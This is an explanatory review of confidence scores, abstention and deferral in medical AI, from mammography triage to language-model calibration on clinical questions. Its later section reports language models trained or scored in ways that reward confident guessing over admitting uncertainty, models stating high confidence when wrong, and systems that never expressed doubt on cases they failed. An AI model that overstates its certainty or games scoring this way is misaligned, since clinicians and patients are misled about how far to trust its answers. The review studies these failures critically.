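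Selective AUROC can also fall when referral is working well. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 100 patients a score of 0.40, 300 a score of 0.10 and 600 a score of 0.02. It labels all of them "absent" and refers the patients with the highest scores first, because those scores are closest to 0.5.

| Patients answered | Ill | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | 0.81 |
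| 900, after referring scores of 0.40 | 42 | 4.7% | 0.70 |
| 600, after also referring scores of 0.10 | 12 | 2.0% | 0.50 |

The error rate drops at each step, as it should. The AUROC also drops, because the referred patients are the ill ones who were easiest to tell from the healthy. The ECE is zero overall but 77% among the ill. The network therefore shows two supposed symptoms of bad uncertainty estimates, a falling AUROC and a high ECE within one class, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

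If this explains MedFuse's results, selective AUROC should fall below ordinary AUROC mainly for rare conditions, where nearly all scores are below 0.5. For common conditions, referral removes scores from the middle and leaves both high and low ones. Consistent with this, selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all eight conditions that affected more than a quarter of the training patients, and lower for 15 of the other 17.

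Another experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare positive labels more weight in training, MedFuse's selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, while its ordinary AUROC barely changed. But its ECE rose from 2.08% to 4.88% and its Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.197, so better calibration was not what raised selective AUROC. More likely, the extra weight pushed the disease scores up, so the most uncertain patients were no longer simply those with the highest scores.

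The study still identifies a real danger. In the example, after the 100 most uncertain patients are referred, the software labels all 42 remaining ill patients as disease-free. The 4.7% error rate does not show this. If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the 300 patients with a score of 0.10 should be treated, even though the network gives "absent" a probability of 90%. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, software that refers patients by confidence in the label will therefore choose the wrong ones, even with perfect probabilities. The rule described earlier avoids this because it weights each kind of error separately.

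### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gave a 5% error rate in 1,000 test cases may do worse on later patients, partly because the developer picked it for doing well in that test. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to allow for this. The developer chooses a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it, and then proceeds as follows:

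1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and try a threshold about halfway down the list.
2. Count the $n$ cases the threshold accepts and the $k$ wrong answers among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit $b$ on the true error rate.
4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the remaining range, which takes about 10 steps for 1,000 cases.

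With $S$ steps, the upper limit is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{S}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. With $\delta$ = 5%, 10 steps, and 15 errors among 600 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 2.5% and the upper limit is about 4.6%, so the threshold meets a target of 5%. Lower targets need more data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the threshold must accept at least 528 calibration cases, even if the model makes no errors on them.

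Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a network that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 others to test it, with $\delta$ = 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. If the confidence score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the network could have answered 94.5% of the images at a 1% error rate, well above the actual 78.6%. These results used the plain confidence score, which on ImageNet gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while a score based on Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20%.

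No error rate in the CIFAR-10 tests exceeded its limit. However, the proof divides $\delta$ among the steps as if the thresholds were fixed in advance. Each threshold actually depends on the errors found so far, so the chance of missing the target could be somewhat above $\delta$. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee for software that labels data automatically.

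This guarantee is closer to what a doctor needs than a conformal one, because it covers single answers instead of sets. Like a conformal guarantee, though, it is an average and holds only for patients similar to the calibration cases. It also counts all errors equally, so software that always answers "normal" meets a 5% target if 4% of patients are ill. A hospital could instead set a target for the share of ill patients whom the software wrongly clears. A 5% target of this kind requires about 100 calibration patients with the disease, even if the software clears none of them.

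### Who gains from abstention?

An overall guarantee also allows the error rate to rise in some groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that abstention can widen the difference in accuracy between groups even as it improves average accuracy, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the problem.

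They explain the effect through margins. An answer's margin is its confidence, measured from zero, and is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins close to zero. The mix of right and wrong answers left in each group depends on how many of its margins are strongly positive and how many are strongly negative. The table shows three groups with bell-shaped margins and a standard deviation of 1. The software answers only if its confidence is at least 1.

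| Accuracy if all are answered | Coverage after abstention | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 20 to 25 points. In the last group, abstention lowers accuracy because the network's most confident answers are mostly wrong, and a stricter threshold would lower it further. With margins like these, abstention helps a group only if the network is right about that group more than half the time.

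A network choosing between two labels can have accuracy below 50% on a group when it relies on a misleading cue. For example, a network that has learned to recognise the portable X-ray machine instead of pneumonia may be confidently wrong about pneumonia patients whose X-rays come from a fixed machine. The 2020 study found that abstention could still work well when a model had equal accuracy across groups before abstaining. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for coping with distribution shift, describes the remedy the study tried, group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. The more obvious remedy of setting a separate threshold for each group would not help the group with 40% accuracy, because no threshold makes its answers reliable.

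Referral rates matter to the groups as well as accuracy. In the table, the software refers 53% of patients in the first group and 67% in the other two. The higher rate could protect the second and third groups if the doctors who see them are accurate, or harm them if referral means a long wait. Jones and colleagues studied only accuracy and left the drawbacks of abstention and unequal coverage to future work.

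Rabanser and Papernot, writing five years later, still list unequal referral as a risk that their analysis does not control. They recommend reporting each part of the gap separately for groups defined by sensitive attributes, and documenting what happens to referred cases. They also warn of deliberate misuse, in which an institution cites uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it does not want to serve. An overall risk–coverage curve would not reveal such misuse, because it does not show who was referred.

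## What do clinicians do with uncertainty estimates?

Referring a case removes it from the network's error count, but somebody still has to decide it, and that person can be wrong too. If the network answers a share $c$ of the cases with an error rate of $e_N$, and people decide the rest with an error rate of $e_H$, the error rate of the whole system is

$$c\,e_N + (1-c)\,e_H$$

Suppose a network refers 200 of 1,000 cases to a doctor because its predictions for them have the lowest confidence. The human error rate on these referred cases, $e_H$, can be much higher than the doctor's usual rate, because images that are hard for a network are often hard for people.

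| Who decides | Errors on the 200 doubtful cases | Errors on the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network decides all | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doctor decides all | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor decides the 200, network the 800 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Network decides the 200, doctor the 800 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The network's confidence score works well here, since the network is wrong on 30% of the doubtful cases and 5% of the others. The network's risk–coverage curve would look good. But referring the doubtful cases to the doctor gives 110 errors in total, more than either the network or the doctor would make by handling every case alone. A hospital that applied the doctor's average error rate of 8% to the referred cases would have expected a total of only 56.

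### Learning to defer

The best arrangement in the table gives each group of cases to whoever makes fewer errors on it, although it leaves the doctor with 800 cases to read. Methods called learning to defer look for such arrangements by modelling the doctor's accuracy as well as the network's. If a human reading costs $r$, as a share of the loss from an error, the software should defer a case $x$ when

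$$P(\text{doctor wrong} \mid x) + r < P(\text{network wrong} \mid x)$$

Chow's rule, described earlier, is the special case in which the left side is the same for every patient.

Some of these methods train the network and the deferral rule together, which a hospital cannot do with a commercial product it is not allowed to alter. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that needs only the score from the product. For each case in a tuning set, the developer records the score, the clinician's decision, and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. CoDoC then estimates the effect of deferring at each score.

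When the software's answer is "disease", deferring to a clinician changes the result only if the clinician would answer "healthy". That raises specificity if the patient is healthy and lowers sensitivity if the patient is ill. Suppose a range of high scores contains 2% of all healthy women and 5% of all women with cancer, and radiologists would clear 80% of those healthy women and 40% of those with cancer. Deferring this range raises specificity by 1.6 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 2.0. If the two count equally, the software should decide these cases itself. If specificity has a weight of 0.6 and sensitivity 0.4, it should defer them, because 0.6 × 1.6 is more than 0.4 × 2.0. For scores below the cut-off, deferring changes the result only if the clinician would answer "disease", which raises sensitivity if the patient is ill and lowers specificity if the patient is healthy.

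Tuning sets usually contain few ill patients, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With plenty of data, smoothing did no better than searching for the best pair of thresholds, but it helped on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

The table shows sensitivity, then specificity, in percent, for some of the tests. The tuberculosis products are used to decide who needs a sputum test after a chest X-ray.

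| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, AI trained elsewhere | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, another developer's AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis in Dhaka, product 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis in Dhaka, product 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

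The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC matched the cancer detection of two radiologists with fewer false alarms, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. It also deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the AI did worse, even though it had no information about age. The results in the third row are less certain because the sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers.

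Dvijotham and colleagues also tested a version that defers to a single radiologist and needs 0.15 readings per woman. They call it more accurate than the usual two readers. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher than theirs, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers, a trade-off many screening programmes would not accept.

In Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial products. The other two, including product 5, were already much better than the radiologists. To check whether any rule based on the score could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test data itself and choose up to ten separate score ranges in which to defer to the radiologists. It still gained almost nothing. A hospital can run the same check before paying radiologists to read a product's doubtful cases.

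### Decision referral in breast screening

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates a method in which the AI's confidence alone determines whether the AI or the radiologist decides one of the two reads. The AI clears exams with very low scores, marks those with very high scores as suspicious, and leaves the rest to the radiologist.

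The AI was developed and tested on data from 1.2 million exams at eight sites. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data, weighted to match a real screening population. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, both worse than the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. Combining the AI with radiologists raised these to 89.8% and 94.3%, with the AI correctly clearing 63% of exams. The combination did better than either alone because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the exams where it was confident. Varying the threshold for suspicious exams raised sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% as specificity fell from 95.0% to 92.1%, with the same share of exams cleared.

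Two features of the simulation limit what it can predict. Every cancer in the data had been found by at least one of the two radiologists, so the simulation could not test the AI on cancers that both had missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, even when it was wrong.

### What radiologists did with the flags

Radiologists at 12 German sites later used Vara's commercial version of this system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged over half of the exams as "normal". If it rated an exam highly suspicious but the radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining exams carried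 no flag, and the radiologists did not see a probability for any exam.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because those women need two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal", 30 seconds on exams without a flag and 99 seconds on exams the AI found highly suspicious. Normal exams are probably quicker to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings without the AI, so these figures do not show how much time the tags saved.

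A "normal" tag could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer, which researchers call automation bias. In the study, when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither used it, they found 25 in 107,164 exams that the AI had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. But radiologists recalled more of these women with the viewer (12.3 per 1,000) than without it (10.8 per 1,000), so the tags did not obviously make them less suspicious. The comparison is weak because radiologists could see the tags in their worklist before choosing a viewer.

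That choice also complicates the main result, because some radiologists read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was 16% higher with the AI. A check with a placebo intervention found almost no remaining bias, which supports the adjustment, but random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some of those women may have been treated unnecessarily.

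### Exams that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, with almost the same gain in cancer detection.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested this in practice with another system. The trial applied both standard double reading and an AI strategy to the exams of 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists did not read the exams that the AI classed as low-risk. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), this strategy cut the workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed to show that the AI strategy was no worse than standard reading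 on recall rate.

The calculation predicted a 15% fall in recalls, but the trial found a 15% rise. The two figures are not directly comparable because the AI systems and screening programmes differed. The unread exams are unlikely to have caused the extra recalls, so these probably came from the third of exams that radiologists did read. The AI also gave radiologists decision support on those exams, which may have made them more suspicious. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, so their suspicion had some basis.

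The best evidence from a randomised trial is for a more cautious design, in which at least one radiologist reads every exam. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read the exam. AI support reduced reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, without more false positives. The AI group also did no worse on interval cancers, the most important outcome for judging whether less human reading is safe. These cancers appear between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. The trial did not test whether software can safely clear exams alone.

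### Rejected images in Thai clinics

In all of these studies, a referred exam went to a radiologist already in the programme, and the woman did not have to do anything. Referral was much more burdensome in Thailand, where Google tested a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

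Google's medical AI rejected eye photographs below a set quality to keep its answers accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it.

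Referred patients who never reach the specialist also add to the system's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease, and the software rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom are ill, and refers them to a specialist. It finds 95% of the other 80 ill patients and misses 4. If half of the 20 ill patients it referred never see the specialist, another 10 go undiagnosed, for a total of 14. If the software had instead graded the poor photographs and missed a fifth of the disease in them, the total would have been 8. Abstaining can therefore increase missed diagnoses even when the network is four times as likely to miss disease in the images it rejects.

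Before the system arrived, as Beede and colleagues describe, nurses emailed photographs to an ophthalmologist, who usually replied within one or two weeks. Sending the rejected photographs the same way would have spared many patients the journey, at least where a specialist could read an image that the software could not. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, but 31.5% of the patients still needed a referral for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image.

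### Should software show its answer, or its reasons?

Kompa and colleagues suggest that software could still show the doctor its own answer when it refers a case, because abstaining is meant to signal doubt, not to hide the output. Leibig and colleagues hid the AI's answer on referred exams so that it would not bias the radiologist.

The better choice depends on whether doctors can tell when to follow the software. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 15% of referred cases and the network on 40%. If the doctor adopts the network's answer in a random quarter of the cases, the error rate rises to about 21%. The rate falls below 15% only if the doctor tends to adopt the network's answer when it is better than their own. The German alerts avoid part of this problem by appearing only after the radiologist has made an independent judgement.

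Kompa and colleagues expect that well-calibrated uncertainty estimates will earn doctors' trust over time, but this is still largely a prediction. In the 30 studies that Loftus and colleagues reviewed, researchers rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients. More trust is also not always better, because a doctor who trusts right and wrong answers equally will accept more of both.

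Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, argues that software should explain its uncertainty as well as give a confidence score. A surgeon might want to know whether the doubt comes from a fault in the image, too little data on similar patients, or variation in the model itself. This is appealing because a faulty image needs retaking, while an unusual patient may need a specialist. Fan suggests mapping uncertain areas in a scan and showing confidence intervals around predicted risks, and would use methods such as Monte Carlo dropout to separate the sources of doubt.

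Fan proposes this approach but does not test it on clinicians, and the deployments give it only limited support. The German alerts included a kind of reason, the location of the suspicious area, but radiologists still rejected more than half of them. Because every alert included a location, the study does not establish whether radiologists would have accepted fewer without it. In Thailand, the nurses knew that image quality was the problem, but the poor lighting remained.

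The stated reason may also be wrong. The ImageNet comparison of twelve methods showed that the usual way of splitting uncertainty into its sources separates them poorly. If software attributes the uncertainty to an ambiguous image when the real cause is an unfamiliar disease, the doctor may order another scan instead of consulting a specialist. Reasons that software can measure directly, such as an underexposed photograph, seem much safer to display than reasons inferred from disagreement among networks.

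## Do language models know when their medical answers are wrong?

The software in these clinics and screening programmes chose from a short list of answers. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead writes a diagnosis as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A doctor needs to know how likely a claim is to be true, but these probabilities only measure how likely each token is to come next.

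The probability of a single wording can understate how often a model gives a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and a model would answer "heart attack" 40% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 40%, "pulmonary embolism" 10% and "blood clot in the lung" 10%. Myocardial infarction is the medical term for a heart attack, so the model gives that diagnosis 80% of the time, although neither wording has a probability above 40%. Longer answers make the problem worse because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A sentence of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.12, even if the model was unsure only about phrasing. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings shows how often the model gives a diagnosis, but not how often that diagnosis is right.

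### Four sources of confidence

| Source | Access | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The provider must release them | One answer |
| Confidence stated in words | Any chat window | One answer, sometimes with a short follow-up |
| Agreement among samples | Any chat window, but many queries | Ten to twenty answers, plus comparing them |
| Predictor trained on activations | The model's internals and a set of marked answers | One answer and a small calculation |

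Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and wording hardly matters. Providers don't always supply these probabilities in full. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, requested them for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and received incomplete values. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes the answer letter, so that letter's probability is likely to be close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak.

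An easier method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) sent each answer back to the model and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is generated text, so it need not match the model's token probabilities.

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. To calculate it, the software samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, using the same formula as for an ensemble's average prediction (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026, *Unanimously Wrong*).

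Suppose ten answers about the chest pain consist of four "heart attack", four "myocardial infarction", one "pulmonary embolism" and one "blood clot in the lung". Treating each wording as different gives an entropy of 1.72 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The extra bit in the first figure comes from uncertainty about phrasing, which makes no difference to the patient.

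The remaining method trains a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right, using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it answers. It resembles the second network that Rabanser and Papernot trained to predict an image classifier's errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a language model's activations contain information about accuracy. But a hospital normally cannot read them in a commercial model, and none of the medical evaluations below used them.

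### Stated confidence against agreement

Early results for stated confidence on medical images were very poor. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on children's wrist X-rays. None of the three models' confidence scores predicted which wrists had fractures better than chance, and Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

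Newer models have improved on this, but unevenly. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases and collected 20 answers to each. The table compares the confidence each model stated with its first answer and an entropy-based measure of agreement across all 20. The AUROC shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

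| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

With 94 cases, each AUROC could easily be off by 0.1, so agreement was clearly the better guide only for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model. Measuring agreement across 20 GPT-5 answers took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens, whereas a single answer took an average of 71 seconds and 6,300 tokens. Running the queries in parallel would reduce the wait but not the cost. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results.

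Agreement between sampled answers cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on US-style medical examination questions. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). The entropy of the answers was zero for all 746, so no cut-off could separate the 100 errors from the correct answers. On a harder set of specialist questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would presumably make fewer such errors, but agreement would still miss them.

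Wang and colleagues try to remedy this with a system that searches for evidence against the model's answer, shows the model what it finds and asks the question again. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for right ones. When they combined this with a check on whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. That is a small improvement for leaving nearly half the questions unanswered.

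### How training can damage calibration

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text by minimizing log loss. Kalai and colleagues argue that this should produce a basic form of calibration. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it assigns more than some fixed probability, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training should already have done that. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 fit this argument. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

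In reinforcement learning from people's preferences, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. Suppose that for some kind of question the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and raters reward right answers. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if each right answer gets one point, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always answers A scores 0.60, so this training pushes the probability of A towards 1.

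This distorts the token probabilities and makes repeated samples agree more than they should. Stated confidence can also be unreliable because preference training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models also favors guessing over answering "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to do well on such tests should never abstain. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

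They propose telling the model in each question that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose an average of 1 point by answering. This is Chow's rule with a referral cost of $1-t$.

Some experimental evidence supports this theoretical argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Better incentives alone are not enough, however, because a model that cannot distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones will abstain on the wrong questions.

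### Examination questions

Only a minority of studies report calibration, according to the review *Large language models in healthcare*. Among those that do, the results are most encouraging on ordinary examination questions. Boie and colleagues asked each of six models 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. GPT-5 answered 91.1% correctly with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly with an ECE of 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but its ECE was 0.094. The older GPT-4o had the worst ECE, at 0.127.

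These averages come from samples of 100 questions, and in samples that small even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance. The best two models were therefore probably better calibrated than their measured ECE indicates. The six models did worst in social and preventive medicine, where their ECE averaged 0.141 and they were consistently overconfident, which chance does not explain.

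Results differ across examination studies. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, the confidence of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in September 2026. The table gives its results with its default level of reasoning.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Average stated probability | ECE | AUROC |
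|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions, some unanswerable | 1,373 | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| Research abstracts | 500 | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.73 |
| Published case reports | 915 | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.77 |

GPT-6 Sol appears worse calibrated than GPT-5, but the two were tested on different questions. In the examination test, the right answer to 162 questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of those were about a nonexistent organ. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for only 8.6% of the 162. These questions made up 12% of the test but about 148 of the model's 237 errors. On questions with a real answer, it was right 94.6% of the time, so its overconfidence there was probably small.

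The older GPT-4o had chosen "I don't know" for 3.7% of these questions, so newer models have barely improved without special prompting. But GPT-4o's rate rose to between 44% and 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol no such warning, so their result measures its default behaviour rather than its ability to spot unanswerable questions.

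GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were too high, but they still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. It gave 93% of its examination answers a probability of 0.9 or more, and 86% of those were right. With a stricter cut-off that kept about half of the answers, 94% were right. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for preset options instead of writing text, had a much lower expected calibration error (0.063). But it was less accurate, and a hospital could not have accepted more answers from Jev than from GPT-6 Sol at the same error rate.

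The published case reports described real patients, but GPT-6 Sol only had to choose among four diagnoses. An older OpenAI model, o1, got 61.9% of such cases right with the options and 31.1% without them, so multiple-choice accuracy overstates how well a model would diagnose without being given options. The answers were also public before GPT-6 Sol's release, so it may have seen some in training.

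### Triage, photographs and difficult patients

In triage, models rank patients by risk better than they estimate each patient's risk. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 invented cases written by clinicians and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. The models had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on a test with 64 emergencies. But each case came in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex, so there seem to have been only four distinct emergencies. With a broader definition of emergency, which gave 640 emergencies, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

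Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. They suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases and choose the score cut-off that gives the fewest errors, weighted by how serious each error is. The cut-off works only while the model keeps ranking patients well and the relation between its scores and outcomes doesn't change.

Results on photos taken by patients are worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence out of five. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the top rating, it agreed with dermatologists 67% of the time. Its confidence correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own (0.08), as did Claude Sonnet 4.6's (0.18), so referring cases where the model had low confidence would not pick out those that dermatologists found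 difficult. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

Some models avoid overconfidence. In *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which used real data on hip patients, GPT-5's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 was sometimes highly confident in wrong decisions. Models can also be underconfident. On diseases that blister the mouth, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3, with similar Brier scores. Claude's Brier score of 0.10 is hard to reconcile with overconfidence as large as its ECE, so Claude was probably right much more often than its stated confidence implied. A hospital therefore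 cannot assume that a confidence correction for one model or task will suit another.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, that doctors had chosen as likely to mislead a model. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed. Claude Fable 5 passed 7 cases and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5. The pass rate is a poor guide to everyday accuracy, because the cases were deliberately hard and no doctors took the same test. More worryingly, no system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case it failed. The researchers did not ask the systems for a confidence score, but most patients would not ask for one either.

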